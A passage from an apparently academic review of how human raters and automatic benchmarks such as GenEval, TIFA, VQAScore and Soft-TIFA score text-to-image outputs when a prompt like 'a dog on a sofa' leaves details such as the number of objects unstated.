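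The same objection also affects the score differently depending on the rating format. Suppose a picture for "a dog on a sofa" shows two dogs, a rater objects to the second, and the word-by-word score is the share of words marked as aligned. The picture scores 4/5 (0.8) if the rater marks only the first "a" as wrong, but 0.6 if the rater marks "a dog". In a twenty-word prompt, marking "a" would lower the score by only 0.05. On a checklist with no question about number, the objection would not change the score.

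Wiles and colleagues found that the rating format could change which of two generators scored higher. The table gives the average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, for the half of the prompts that came from existing collections.

| Generator | Graded scale | Word by word | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
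| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four generators, did better than Imagen when people rated images on a graded scale or word by word, but worse when they used a checklist or compared images side by side. All of these differences were statistically significant. These generators are now obsolete, but comparisons of newer ones could also depend on the rating format.

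The checklist is known to mishandle negation. For a prompt that ruled out cars, the software generated a question about whether there were cars. Images from all four generators got full marks when rated word by word, but only 0.5 to 0.67 on the checklist. However, this kind of fault lowers every generator's score, so it doesn't explain why the order changed.

Raters agreed least when they compared images side by side. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 in that format, and from 0.57 to 0.82 in the word-by-word and checklist formats. People in the laboratory agreed almost completely when choosing between pictures, but those pictures differed only in what the experimenters had added or removed. Two generated images may each get something different wrong, so the rater has to decide, for example, whether a missing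 cup is worse than a wrong colour. Scores from the other three formats predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70 percent of the time.

Wiles and colleagues then kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed. Among the skill-testing prompts that remained, the generators ranked in the same order under all four formats. The prompts that divided raters most tended to be long, and many used names or descriptions that people may judge by different standards. Examples include "a bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", which requires the rater to know a Scottish soft drink, and "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal". Dropping such prompts makes rankings more stable, but it also removes many of the cases in which people understand a prompt differently. A benchmark built only from the remaining prompts would underestimate how often users and raters disagree.

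### Faults that a form has no place for

The word-by-word format comes from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), in which raters clicked on the words that an image did not match. Their instructions listed the possible errors as missing things, incorrect attributes, actions, numbers and positions, and "other" inconsistencies. Raters had to click on a number if the count in the image differed from the one "specified in the text". For the prompt "a dog on a sofa", they would first have to decide whether "a" specifies a number.

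An unrequested cat is even harder to record. A rater could call it an "other" inconsistency, but the instructions were to click on the word concerned, and the prompt has no word for the cat. A rater who strongly objected to the cat would probably leave the same marks as one who didn't notice it. The lack of complaints about additions in such data is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind them.

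The high agreement between raters in the word-by-word and checklist formats may have a similar explanation. Both formats break the task into parts, which should make it easier. But raters also don't have to judge what the prompt excludes, which may be what people disagree about most.

### Counting objects without seeing the prompt

Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, hid the prompt from the raters, so raters didn't have to decide what a number in it meant. For an image made from "1 cat", raters answered "How many cats are in the image?" by typing a number. Five people saw each image, and the cat image counted as correct only if their most common answer was 1.

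The researchers applied the exact reading of "one" after the raters had finished, so a picture of two cats fails even if none of the five raters would have objected to it. This makes the counts better evidence about what the images show, because raters' expectations about the prompt can't influence them. But the counts don't measure how much an extra cat matters to anyone.

Even without a prompt to interpret, raters sometimes disagreed. All five gave the same count in 77.5 percent of cases, and at least three agreed in 96.5 percent. For an image made from "8 eggs", the raters counted 4, 0, 4, 4 and 0 eggs. The eggs were cracked or fried, and some raters later explained that they considered a fried egg a dish, not an egg. For "1 leaf", four raters counted seven leaves and one counted a single leaf.

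Partly visible or malformed animals caused other problems. The raters' counts for a picture of "one manatee" were 1.5, 1.5, 1, 2 and 1. After the researchers rounded up the halves, the most common answer was 2, so the picture failed.

Objects in the background were also hard to count. Given a prompt for one kangaroo, the generator DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a large kangaroo with several much smaller ones behind it. Raters were supposed to count the foreground and background separately in such cases, and the researchers kept only the foreground count, so a picture with one prominent kangaroo could pass. But some raters gave a single total, partly because it was often unclear where the foreground ended, and the same kind of picture could then fail. The prompt "a dog on a sofa" raises the same problem if the picture also shows a second dog asleep in a far corner of the room. A rule that counts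 every visible dog would treat that dog the same as one on the sofa.

For prompts with vague quantities, raters answered the question "Which line describes the image the best?" For a picture of a vase, the choices were no flowers, only a few flowers, or many flowers. Kajić and colleagues also collected counts for these images and compared them with the most common description. "No" corresponded to a count of zero, and "many" to counts above ten. "Few" appeared for counts from 1 to 10 and was the only label for counts from 3 to 7.

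"Few" seems to have a clear central range and uncertain edges, as the threshold account of vague words predicts. But raters had no other choice between "no" and "many", and they would probably have used "few" less often for small counts if the form had offered "one" or "a couple". Taking the most common answer also hid some disagreement. For one picture of a vase, two people chose "many", two chose "only a few" and one chose "no flowers".

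Whether raters said an object was absent depended on what they counted as that object. One image, generated from a prompt for a watermelon with many seeds, showed small objects in the fruit that looked like some kind of seed. Four of the five raters still chose "no seeds in the watermelon". Kajić and colleagues suggest that people expected watermelon seeds in particular. If so, the raters' assumptions about what watermelons contain affected their judgment even though they hadn't seen the prompt.

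To judge "as many as", raters first had to identify two kinds of object. They then chose one of five descriptions of the image. When a generator blended trowels with manatees into grey, trowel-shaped bodies, one of the five raters saw neither trowels nor manatees, two saw only one of the two kinds, one saw equal numbers, and one saw more trowels. They disagreed about what the objects were, so their answers are weak evidence of how people understand "as many as".

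### The untested case of "a dog"

No study seems to have changed only the number of objects in the picture while keeping the same prompt with "a". The counting study comes closest on number, but its prompts for a single object used "one" or "1", and its raters counted objects instead of judging faithfulness. The study of four formats did collect faithfulness ratings for prompts with "a", and its raters agreed closely on images for prompts such as "a black fish" and "a red motorcycle". But the researchers did not compare images of one fish with images of two, so the agreement could mean only that most of the images were clearly right.

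The closest evidence on additions is still the laboratory test by Jasbi and colleagues with a cat and a dog on a card, so designers have to choose a rule for generated images without direct evidence. The instructions for an AI judge in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) define "a cat" as exactly one cat, but allow extra elements that the prompt doesn't mention. A judge following them would count a second dog on the sofa as a fault, but not a cat beside the dog. Some people would probably agree, since the second dog contradicts "one dog" and the cat contradicts nothing specific in the prompt. Others might prefer two dogs to a dog and a cat, because then everything on the sofa is a dog.

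Researchers could test this directly by editing one picture of a dog on a sofa, adding a second dog in one version and a cat in another. Editing would keep the first dog, the sofa and the lighting the same, which generating separate pictures would not. Some raters would each see only one version, and others would see the versions side by side. Repeating the test with "a street with a car" would show whether the penalty for an extra object depends on what people expect to find in the scene.

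### Assuming the normal case

Raters also differ in how much they assume about what a picture shows. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) studied this with 225 statements in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. Five people judged each statement against a short written description, and later against the photograph the description came from. They could answer "definitely true", "definitely false" or "not enough information". They also explained their answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The photographs were not generated, but judging whether a statement is true of a photograph is much like judging whether an image fits a prompt.

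Five people saw a photograph of a dog playing with a football and judged the statement that the dog was happy. Two answered "definitely true", assuming that a playing dog is most likely happy. The other three answered "not enough information", because it is hard to tell how a dog feels. Each person gave the same answer for the written description as for the photograph.

The two who answered "definitely true" made a default inference, while the other three wanted evidence. If all five had to rate the picture yes or no for the prompt "a happy dog", those three would have to decide whether missing evidence is a fault. The picture would get 100 percent approval if all three said yes and 40 percent if all three said no, even though the five people could think the same things about the dog in both cases.

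In another case, people disagreed more when they saw the photograph than when they read only the description. The description was "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the statement was "A hunter is posing with his dog." With only the description, all five said there was not enough information. With the photograph, two still said so. Two said the statement was false, because the man was shooting and not posing. One said it was true, because the man was hunting and the dog was behaving like a hunting dog. Riedler and colleagues suggest that people simplify a crowded scene by focusing on one part of it. The person who answered "true" apparently focused on "hunter", and the two who answered "false" on "posing".

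People can also disagree because they know different things. One photograph showed two snarling black dogs, and the statement about it was that they were pit bulls. Two people agreed, two disagreed, and one couldn't tell. A picture for the prompt "a pit bull on a sofa" could therefore get mixed ratings from people who agree about what the prompt means.

Replacing the description with the photograph reduced disagreement on 63 of the 225 statements and increased it on 85. Average disagreement did not clearly change. Some details that a photograph adds are themselves open to interpretation.

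People may be more willing to make assumptions if the question invites them to. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) studied AI captions that mention people who aren't in the picture. Judges chose between a model's captions from before and after it was trained to avoid this. They chose the newer caption 71 percent of the time when told to click the one that "better describes the image", and 65 percent of the time when told to click the one that "better describes what might be happening in this scene". A drop is expected, since the second wording gives people more room to imagine someone outside the frame, but with only 20 judges in the analysis, the difference is suggestive at most.

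Raters may have less reason to withhold judgment about a generated image than about a photograph. A viewer can be wrong about the mood of a photographed dog, but a generated dog has no mood apart from what the picture suggests, so a rater may accept it as happy if it looks happy.

### Stated and unstated expectations

*CulturalFrames* (2025) separates the expectations stated in a prompt from the unstated ones that people in a particular country would have. For a prompt such as "a bride at a wedding in India", a picture with no bride would fail a stated expectation, while a picture of a bride in a plain white dress might match the words but fail an unstated one. The benchmark has 983 prompts covering ten countries, and 3,637 images with three human judgments each.

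Images failed to meet cultural expectations 44 percent of the time on average. The failure rates for stated and unstated expectations are higher, at 68 and 49 percent. These are presumably shares of the failures, because a picture that misses a stated expectation has already failed overall. If so, raters reported a missed stated expectation in about 30 percent of all judgments (0.44 × 0.68) and a missed unstated one in about 22 percent (0.44 × 0.49). Some pictures would also have failed in both ways, since 68 and 49 percent add up to more than 100 percent.

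Raters often mark images down for things the prompt never mentioned, which is hard to reconcile with a purely literal standard. But stated expectations still account for more of the failures, even in a benchmark designed around cultural knowledge. This doesn't show that people care more about what the prompt states, because generators may have met more of the unstated expectations, or raters may find it easier to identify a missing object than to explain why a scene looks foreign.

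The benchmark used several raters from each country, who didn't always agree about what was normal there. An unstated expectation may be shared only within a region, a religion or a generation, so three people's ratings may not represent the country. The raters also saw only one image per generator for each prompt, which made stereotypes hard to identify.

### Figures of speech drawn literally

*Presence Is Not Faithfulness* also measured how often generators draw figures of speech literally, such as by drawing an actual dragon for "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up". An image with this mistake would score higher on a checklist that includes whether the picture contains a dragon.

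The study tested five generators on 193 such sentences. A vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 3 on each of four questions: whether the real subject was visible, whether the object of comparison stayed out of the picture, whether the scene was coherent, and whether the figurative meaning came across. Only 33.6 percent of the images got full marks for leaving the object out, and 57.9 percent got 0 or 1. On each of the other three questions, more than 70 percent got full marks.

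About 82 percent of the images got full marks for figurative meaning, so at least 40 percent of all the images must have done so while scoring 0 or 1 for leaving the object out. In one case, the sentence compared a sunset to wine, and the generator drew a reddish sky with a glass of wine in the foreground. A viewer could understand the comparison from that picture, perhaps more easily than from the sky alone. The glass is a fault if the picture is meant to show only what exists in the scene, but not otherwise.

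For 200 of the images, the researchers also had a model write and answer an ordinary checklist based on the prompt, and 168 images got a perfect score. The checklist scores were almost unrelated to the scores from the four questions (rank correlation −0.04). Of the five image generators, GPT-Image-2 ranked first on the checklist and fourth on the four questions, while Grok Imagine ranked last on the checklist and first on the four questions.

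Twelve people then answered the same four questions about 30 images, and their average scores agreed closely with the model's (a rank correlation of 0.94). This is good evidence that people and the model identify the same objects. It is weaker evidence that people consider the objects a fault, because the scoring method already counted them as one. A person asked only "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" might give the wine glass a low score, give it a high score, or not consider it.

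*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) addresses more directly whether such content matters. Two annotators looked at objects that a prompt mentions but does not place in the scene. They labelled an object disruptive if it broke the scene, integrated if it appeared in a form the prompt allowed, and silent if the prompt did not call for it but it looked as if it belonged. One prompt compared a new employee absorbing every instruction to a sponge soaking up water, and the picture showed a sponge in the office. One annotator thought an office might well contain a sponge, while the other thought it was out of place.

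The annotators also disagreed about a prompt in which a woman makes breakfast and wonders what her cat, which is living with her parents, is doing. The picture showed the cat. One annotator accepted this as a way to show her thoughts, while the other thought it wrongly placed the cat in the scene. Unlike the cat on the sofa, this cat is mentioned in the prompt, so a rule against unmentioned objects would not exclude it. To reject it, raters would have to infer from the prompt that the cat is somewhere else.

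### Meaning, mistakes and taste

Ratings alone may not show whether people disagree because they were careless or because they understood the question differently. In the counting study, five people counted the chocolates to the left of a fish in one image. The researchers expected 4, but the answers were 4, 0, 0, 2 and 0, and they concluded that most of these were mistakes. The answers for the eggs were similarly scattered, but some of the people who wrote 0 had a sensible reason, which the researchers learned only by asking.

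A rater who gives the same verdict twice, for the same reason, is probably not being careless. If the five people who judged the happy dog had each been guessing, with a 60 percent chance of "not enough information" and a 40 percent chance of "definitely true", all five would have repeated their first answer only about 3 percent of the time. However, a few such repetitions are likely among 225 statements, and people may remember what they said before.

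Most people who disagreed about a photograph were also fairly sure of their answers. When the five people split three to two, their average confidence was 4.76 out of 6, compared with 5.41 when they were unanimous. If raters of generated images are similar, telling them to take more care would remove only some of the disagreement.

Agreement can also be misleading, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations. Each pair came from one person who had judged the same statement twice, once with the description and once with the photograph. In 157 pairs, the person gave the same answer but a different reason. Similarly, two people might both reject the picture of two dogs, one because the user asked for a single dog and the other because the second dog has a deformed paw.

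Some differences in ratings come from how people use the answer options. Three people rated an image for "The raccoon holds the cat" as 2, 3 and 4 on the graded scale. Wiles and colleagues think all three saw the same imperfect match and penalised it by different amounts. In the study with photographs, one person gave different answers about whether a scene was in Colorado, despite being equally uncertain both times. Given the description, they answered "not enough information" because it could be Colorado. Given the photograph, they answered "definitely false" because nothing showed that it was.

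Raters' taste is the hardest influence to separate from their judgement of whether an image matches its prompt. One image for "A giraffe stands in the field" matched the prompt but was in shades of grey. Two raters gave it a 5 and the third gave it a 4. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the third rater took off a point for the lack of colour, which they treat as separate from faithfulness. However, the rater may have reasoned that someone who wanted a black-and-white picture would have asked for one. The rater would then be assuming that pictures are in colour by default, much as people assume that a dog has four legs.

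Changing the prompt while keeping the picture could distinguish these explanations. If the rater gives the grey giraffe a 5 for "a black-and-white photo of a giraffe in a field", the original objection was to the mismatch. If the score stays at 4, the rater probably prefers colour. The same test would work for the picture of two dogs. A rater who marks it down for "a dog on a sofa" but not for "two dogs on a sofa" is responding to the number in the prompt. A rater who marks it down both times may find the sofa too crowded.

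## How benchmarks score what the prompt leaves open

An automatic benchmark applies one rule to every image, so its scores don't vary with a rater's mood or taste. But its designers still have to decide what each prompt requires, and they often record that decision only in an appendix or in software settings.

### "A book" and "three books"

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a widely used benchmark built around an object detector, a program that finds objects in an image, names them and draws a box around each. Its 553 prompts come from templates such as "a photo of a dog" and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. Each image is scored as correct or incorrect, and a correct image must contain everything the prompt specifies.

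Outside the counting task, the rule sets no upper limit on the number of objects, so an image with three books and two laptops is correct for "a photo of a book and a laptop". Counting prompts ask for two, three or four objects of one kind, and the number has to match exactly, so an image with four books fails for "a photo of three books".

Both rules are literal if Kennedy is right about number words, but on Horn's early view the rule for "three" is pragmatic. The rules also differ for a practical reason, because if the counting task accepted extra objects, a generator could pass by filling every picture with books. No prompt in the benchmark uses "one", so its scores can't show whether a generator treats "one dog" differently from "a dog".

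The detector also gives each object a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software ignores objects below a threshold. The threshold is normally 0.3, but Ghosh and colleagues raised it to 0.9 for counting because the detector reported too many boxes when an image held several objects of one kind. The change increased agreement with human annotators from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa. As a result, a half-hidden dog with a confidence of 0.6 satisfies "a photo of a dog" but doesn't count towards "a photo of two dogs".

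To compare the software with people, the researchers collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. Annotators counted the objects named in the prompt and rated from 1 to 4 how well the image fitted the prompt. A 4 meant the image fully captured the meaning, a 3 that it missed one of many elements (objects and attributes specified by the text), a 2 that it missed several or most, and a 1 that it was unrelated. The scale did not cover additions, so an annotator who disliked the extra books had no obvious mark to give.

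The software agreed with annotators 83 percent of the time about whether an image was correct, and annotators agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the detector usually finds the right objects, but weaker evidence that people accept extra objects.

### Where "left of" begins

GenEval judges position from the detector's boxes. Object B is to the left of object A if

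x_B < x_A − c(w_A + w_B),

where *x* is the horizontal centre of a box, *w* is its width, and *c* is 0.1. Without the last term, a difference of one pixel would be enough. Annotators didn't see merged or heavily overlapping objects as one beside the other, so Ghosh and colleagues added a minimum distance and chose the value of *c* that agreed best with annotators.

Suppose a sofa's box is 500 pixels wide and centred at 600, and a dog's box is 200 pixels wide. The minimum distance is 0.1 × (500 + 200), or 70 pixels, so the dog's centre must lie left of 530. A dog centred at 450 passes, even though its box runs from 350 to 550 and the sofa's from 350 to 850. That dog could be sitting on the left end of the sofa, and most people would then say it was on the sofa, not to the left of it.

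The annotators only had to say whether one object was to the left or right of the other in the flat image, a question with a sensible answer even for a dog on a sofa. Their answers helped place the boundary, but they don't show that "a dog to the left of a sofa" is a good description of every image that passes.

On position, the software agreed with annotators 82 percent of the time, slightly more often than annotators agreed with each other (80 percent). This can happen when people draw the line for a vague word in different places, because a rule that draws it near the middle will agree with most of them.

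To score colour, the software crops the image to the object, greys out the background and picks the best match from ten colour names. Ghosh and colleagues left out grey because they found that grey objects tended to look nearly black or white.

### Checking the benchmark against people

By 2025, GenEval's scores no longer matched human judgment. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 annotations of images from eight generators, with three annotators per image. Annotators answered yes or no to "Does the image align with the prompt?" and answered a separate question about quality, to keep the two judgments apart. An image counted as correct if most of its annotators answered yes to the alignment question. The table gives the percentage of correct images for five of the generators.

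| Generator | GenEval's software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap was 17.7 points for Gemini, while papers on new generators often report gains of only two or three points over earlier ones. The software also ranked Qwen-Image above Gemini, while people ranked Gemini higher. With automatically expanded prompts, people accepted at least 94.8 percent of the images from each of four leading models (Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini), so the benchmark can barely distinguish between them.

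Kamath and colleagues blame the detector, which was trained on older images. In one case, it labelled a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird. Its training photographs tended to show toothbrushes in bathrooms or in people's hands, and birds in the sky. The error resembles a default inference, since the detector relied on where such objects normally appear, but nobody chose this default as part of the scoring rule.

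The high human scores also mean that annotators can't have objected to extra objects often. With expanded prompts, they accepted 96.7 percent of Gemini's images, so either few of those images had extra objects or most annotators didn't mind them, but we can't tell which from the totals. People and software may still have disagreed about individual Stable Diffusion 2.1 images despite the small gap between their scores, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

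### From a prompt to a list of questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, used questions in place of a fixed set of object checks. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt and sorts them into categories such as animal, colour and counting.
2. It writes two questions for each element, one that should get the answer "yes" and one multiple-choice question.
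3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the software drops any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

For the prompt "three dogs", the questions include "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" The language model learns to write these questions from 15 worked examples, one of which is "A red colored dog." There, the line for counting is blank, and the questions cover only whether this is a dog, what animal it is, whether it is red and what colour it is. The model therefore learns not to write a counting question when the prompt says "a". Only 986 of the benchmark's 25,829 questions, about 4 percent, are about counting.

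The multiple-choice questions can penalise an addition by accident. If the choices for "What animal is in the picture?" are dog, cat, bird and fish, and the picture shows a dog and a cat, two answers are true but only "dog" is scored as correct. Adding a second dog doesn't cause this problem, because "dog" is still the only true answer.

Hu and colleagues compared TIFA with human ratings on a five-point scale and found a rank correlation of 0.60, against 0.33 for CLIPScore, an older measure of the overall similarity between an image and a text. But the raters had instructions to count missing or misrepresented elements, which is close to what TIFA counts. The correlation therefore shows that the software can do this task fairly well, but not that people would ignore additions if they could judge the picture freely.

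In *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), Cho, Hu and colleagues found that such question lists often contained duplicates or questions that covered several details at once. Their method draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on meaning and breaks a prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false. A language model turns each statement into a yes/no question, under instructions to add nothing the prompt doesn't explicitly describe.

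The method also records which questions depend on others. If there is no motorcycle, "Is the motorcycle blue?" automatically counts as "no", so the judge can't give the picture credit for the motorcycle's colour.

For "a dog on a sofa", the method would use three questions to check whether there is a dog, whether there is a sofa and whether the dog is on the sofa. A picture of two dogs on a sofa would score 3/3, because the answer to "Is there a dog?" is yes if there is at least one. "Is there one dog?" could be read as meaning exactly one.

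The effect on the score depends on whether the designer adds the stricter question or uses it to replace an existing one. If "Is there exactly one dog?" is an extra question, the two-dog picture scores 3/4. If "Is there one dog?" replaces "Is there a dog?", the answer is "no", and the question about the dog being on the sofa then also counts as "no", even though both dogs are on the sofa. The score falls to 1/3.

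"Is the dog on the sofa?" also assumes there is only one dog. If one dog is on the sofa and another is on the floor, the question has no clear answer. A picture with two dogs can therefore be hard to score even if no question on the list asks how many there are.

It can be hard to decide what a prompt states explicitly. For "A table topped with bags of luggage and purses," a human annotator left it implicit that the purses were on the table, while the software wrote a question about it. For a prompt about giraffes in "their enclosure," the software treated the giraffes' ownership of the enclosure as a detail to check, though a picture can hardly show that.

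People may also read more into a question than its writer intended, even when a benchmark splits the prompt into literal questions. One prompt asked for a sign that says "no dogs" but shows a happy dog. When asked "Does the sign say 'no dogs'?", the vision-language model answered "yes" and people answered "no". Cho and colleagues explain that people took the question to mean "Does the sign say *only* 'no dogs'?"

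Across the full set of prompts, the automatic judge gave the three generators average scores between 80 and 84 percent, while people answering the same questions gave them between 59 and 66 percent. The gap was especially large for counting, text within images, and prompts written by real users, which often ask for qualities such as "highly detailed".

### One question for the whole prompt

Splitting a prompt can lose the connections between its parts. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". The Davidsonian method turned this prompt into questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". A picture that swapped the two moods could get a "yes" to both.

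Their alternative, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. It did better than methods that use lists of questions on tests where software has to match two similar captions to two images.

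A designer can find out whether the two-dog picture passes a checklist by reading the questions, but its VQAScore depends on how the model has learned to answer questions about pictures. The score measures how likely a "Yes" is, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a more serious fault. A score of 0.6 could reflect uncertainty about whether the second shape is a dog, or about whether two dogs count as "a dog".

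A researcher could test how the scoring model reads "a dog" by having it score one picture of two dogs against three prompts: "a dog on a sofa", "exactly one dog on a sofa" and "two dogs on a sofa". On a literal reading, "a dog" means at least one dog and should score about as high as "two dogs". On a pragmatic reading, it means only one dog and should score closer to "exactly one dog".

### Combining the answers in GenEval 2

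Kamath and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts made from templates. They measure a prompt's difficulty in atoms, the separate details that the image must match. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. The word "a" adds no atom, so a second sheep would not count as an error, though a fourth pig would.

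The templates combine words at random, producing scenes such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. Few people have expectations about where such objects normally go, so these prompts give less basis for default inferences than ordinary prompts do. The templates also avoid ambiguous prompts, such as an older benchmark's sentence about the taste and smell of aged wine.

The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question for each atom and uses the probability that a vision-language model gives to the expected answer. If a prompt has *N* atoms and the probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the two versions of the score are:

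- Arithmetic mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N
- Geometric mean: (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates what share of the details are right, while the geometric mean comes closer to measuring whether the whole prompt is right. If three atoms score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is about 0.52. The human scores use an all-or-nothing rule, so one wrong atom makes the whole image incorrect. By that rule, the best generator got only 35.8 percent of prompts right, although 85.3 percent of its atoms were correct.

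The geometric version matched human verdicts slightly better than the other methods. It scored a correct image above an incorrect one about 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for VQAScore and 91.6 percent for TIFA. But the annotators reached their verdicts by checking the same atoms as the automatic method. Neither checklist had an item for the number of objects when a prompt says "a", so the comparison can't show whether people care about that number.

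The automatic judge differed most from people on verbs. It gave "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over" an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0. Kamath and colleagues conclude that vision-language models still need to improve at judging subtle relations. People may also have been more willing to assume an action that the picture doesn't prove. A viewer who has read "chasing" can easily assume that a still picture of two running animals shows one chasing the other.

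### Marks for unstated content

Some benchmarks require a picture to show things that the prompt never states. One is *T2I-ReasonBench*, which Kamath and colleagues class as a test of world knowledge and reasoning. Its idiom scale gives the top mark only to pictures that convey the intended meaning, so it can reverse the result of a literal checklist. For "It's raining cats and dogs," a checklist would ask whether the picture shows cats and whether it shows dogs, and a picture of heavy rain would fail both questions. On the idiom scale, the same picture could get a 5, and a picture of falling animals a 1.

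The scale depends on giving raters the idiom's meaning. To apply the same approach to "a dog on a sofa", the designer, rather than the raters, would have to decide whether it means "one dog on a sofa" or "at least one dog on a sofa".

A list of questions can also be based on a pragmatic reading of the prompt. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* adapts TIFA's format to figures of speech and deducts points when an image shows a figurative object literally. TIFA would normally reward that object because the prompt names it.

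### Penalties for extra objects

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, penalise additions directly. For each image, one model writes a list of weighted criteria and a different model applies them. Positive criteria come from the prompt and are worth 1 to 10 points. Negative criteria cost 1 to 10 points and cover faults such as unrequested objects, duplicated subjects and distorted bodies. The score is

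max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available × 100).

One prompt described a swimming competition with four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. Hunyuan 3.0 drew only three swimmers and garbled the numbers. Its image earned 23 of 51 points and lost 16 in penalties, for a score of 13.7. Gemini 3 Pro Image drew the right number of swimmers on the blocks but lost points for extra swimmers elsewhere by the pool. The benchmark thus scored the requested number of swimmers separately from unrequested additions.

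For "a dog on a sofa", hypothetical criteria might give 10 points for the dog, 7 for the sofa and 8 for the dog being on it, with a penalty of 5 for a duplicated dog. The two-dog picture would score (25 − 5) / 25 × 100, or 80. But it would score 100 if the judge took "duplicated" to mean an unnatural copy and the second dog was clearly a different animal.

The model that writes the criteria sees the image first, so it can name an object it notices is repeated. A picture with two dogs could get a specific criterion about duplicate dogs, while a picture with one dog gets only a general one. Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the criteria less independent of the image than criteria written from the prompt alone.

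Their prompts are also the 48 hardest in a collection of detailed descriptions of real photographs, and the judge compares each generated image with the original photograph. It can easily identify an extra swimmer as an addition if the photograph doesn't have one, but a prompt like "a dog on a sofa" has no original photograph. The researchers didn't check the scores against human ratings, so the rubric's penalties may not match how much an addition matters to people.

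### Words that are hard to check

*FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list of checks to improve an image while making it. It is an image-generation method, not a benchmark, but it depends on a scoring rule. The model makes an image and breaks the prompt into details it can check, such as objects, colours, counts and positions. It then answers a yes/no question about each detail and edits the image wherever the answer is "no". During training, a separate judge repeats the process, and the image's reward is the share of "yes" answers.

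The model drops words such as "beautiful" and "vibrant" because they are subjective or hard to verify. This avoids arguments over borderline cases, but it also misses clear failures. People may disagree about how strong the colours must be for a picture to be vibrant, but nearly everyone would agree that a uniformly grey one isn't, and under this rule it loses no points for this.

Whether the two-dog picture changes depends on how the model breaks up the prompt. If the model lists a dog, a sofa and the relation between them, every answer is "yes" and the picture stays as it is. If it also lists a count of one dog, the answer for the count is "no" and the model tries to remove the second dog.

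In Kim and colleagues' tests, two rounds of correction raised the GenEval counting score from 0.59 to 0.72, while the score for single objects stayed at 0.99. Counting had more room to improve, but GenEval also marks a picture with an extra dog as correct for "a photo of a dog", so removing the extra dog couldn't raise the score.

### One picture under each rule

The table applies these rules to the prompt "a dog on a sofa" and a picture that clearly shows two dogs lying on a sofa. It assumes the software recognises everything correctly. The judge in the last row comes from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, and its instructions define "a cat" as exactly one cat.

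| Rule | What it checks | Result for the two-dog picture |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval's rule for "a" | At least one dog and at least one sofa (the templates don't use "on") | Correct |
| GenEval's counting rule, if extended to "one dog" | Exactly one dog | Incorrect |
| TIFA | The dog, the sofa and the relation, but not the number | Full marks |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | "Is there a dog?", "Is there a sofa?", "Is the dog on the sofa?" | 3/3 |
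| The same list with "Is there one dog?" in place of "Is there a dog?" | Exactly one dog, a sofa, and the dog on the sofa | 1/3 |
| VQAScore | The whole prompt in one question | Depends on how the model reads "a dog" |
| Soft-TIFA | Three atoms, none for "a" | Close to 1 |
| *T2I-ReasonBench*'s idiom scale, if extended to this prompt | Whether the picture conveys the meaning given to raters | Depends on whether that meaning is "one dog" |
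| Weighted criteria from Abdoli and colleagues, with the invented weights above | Requested content, minus penalties for additions | 80 out of 100 if the second dog counts as a duplicate, otherwise 100 |
| FiRe | Each detail that the model lists | Full reward, unless the list includes a count of one |
| A judge told that "a" means exactly one | The number of dogs | At fault |

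## How image generators fill in the missing details

When a prompt such as "a dog on a sofa" leaves details open, the generator may fill them in with whatever its training has made most likely. A language model may also expand the prompt before the generator runs, or the system may ask the user what they want.

### Learned defaults

A generator starts each picture from random noise, so one prompt can produce many different pictures. In practice they are often alike. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured this for everyday objects. For a cookie, a language model writes six prompts that don't mention its shape, three with ordinary settings and three with odd ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". The generator makes 100 images for each prompt, and a vision-language model reports the shape in each image. The diversity score is the normalised entropy of the answers:

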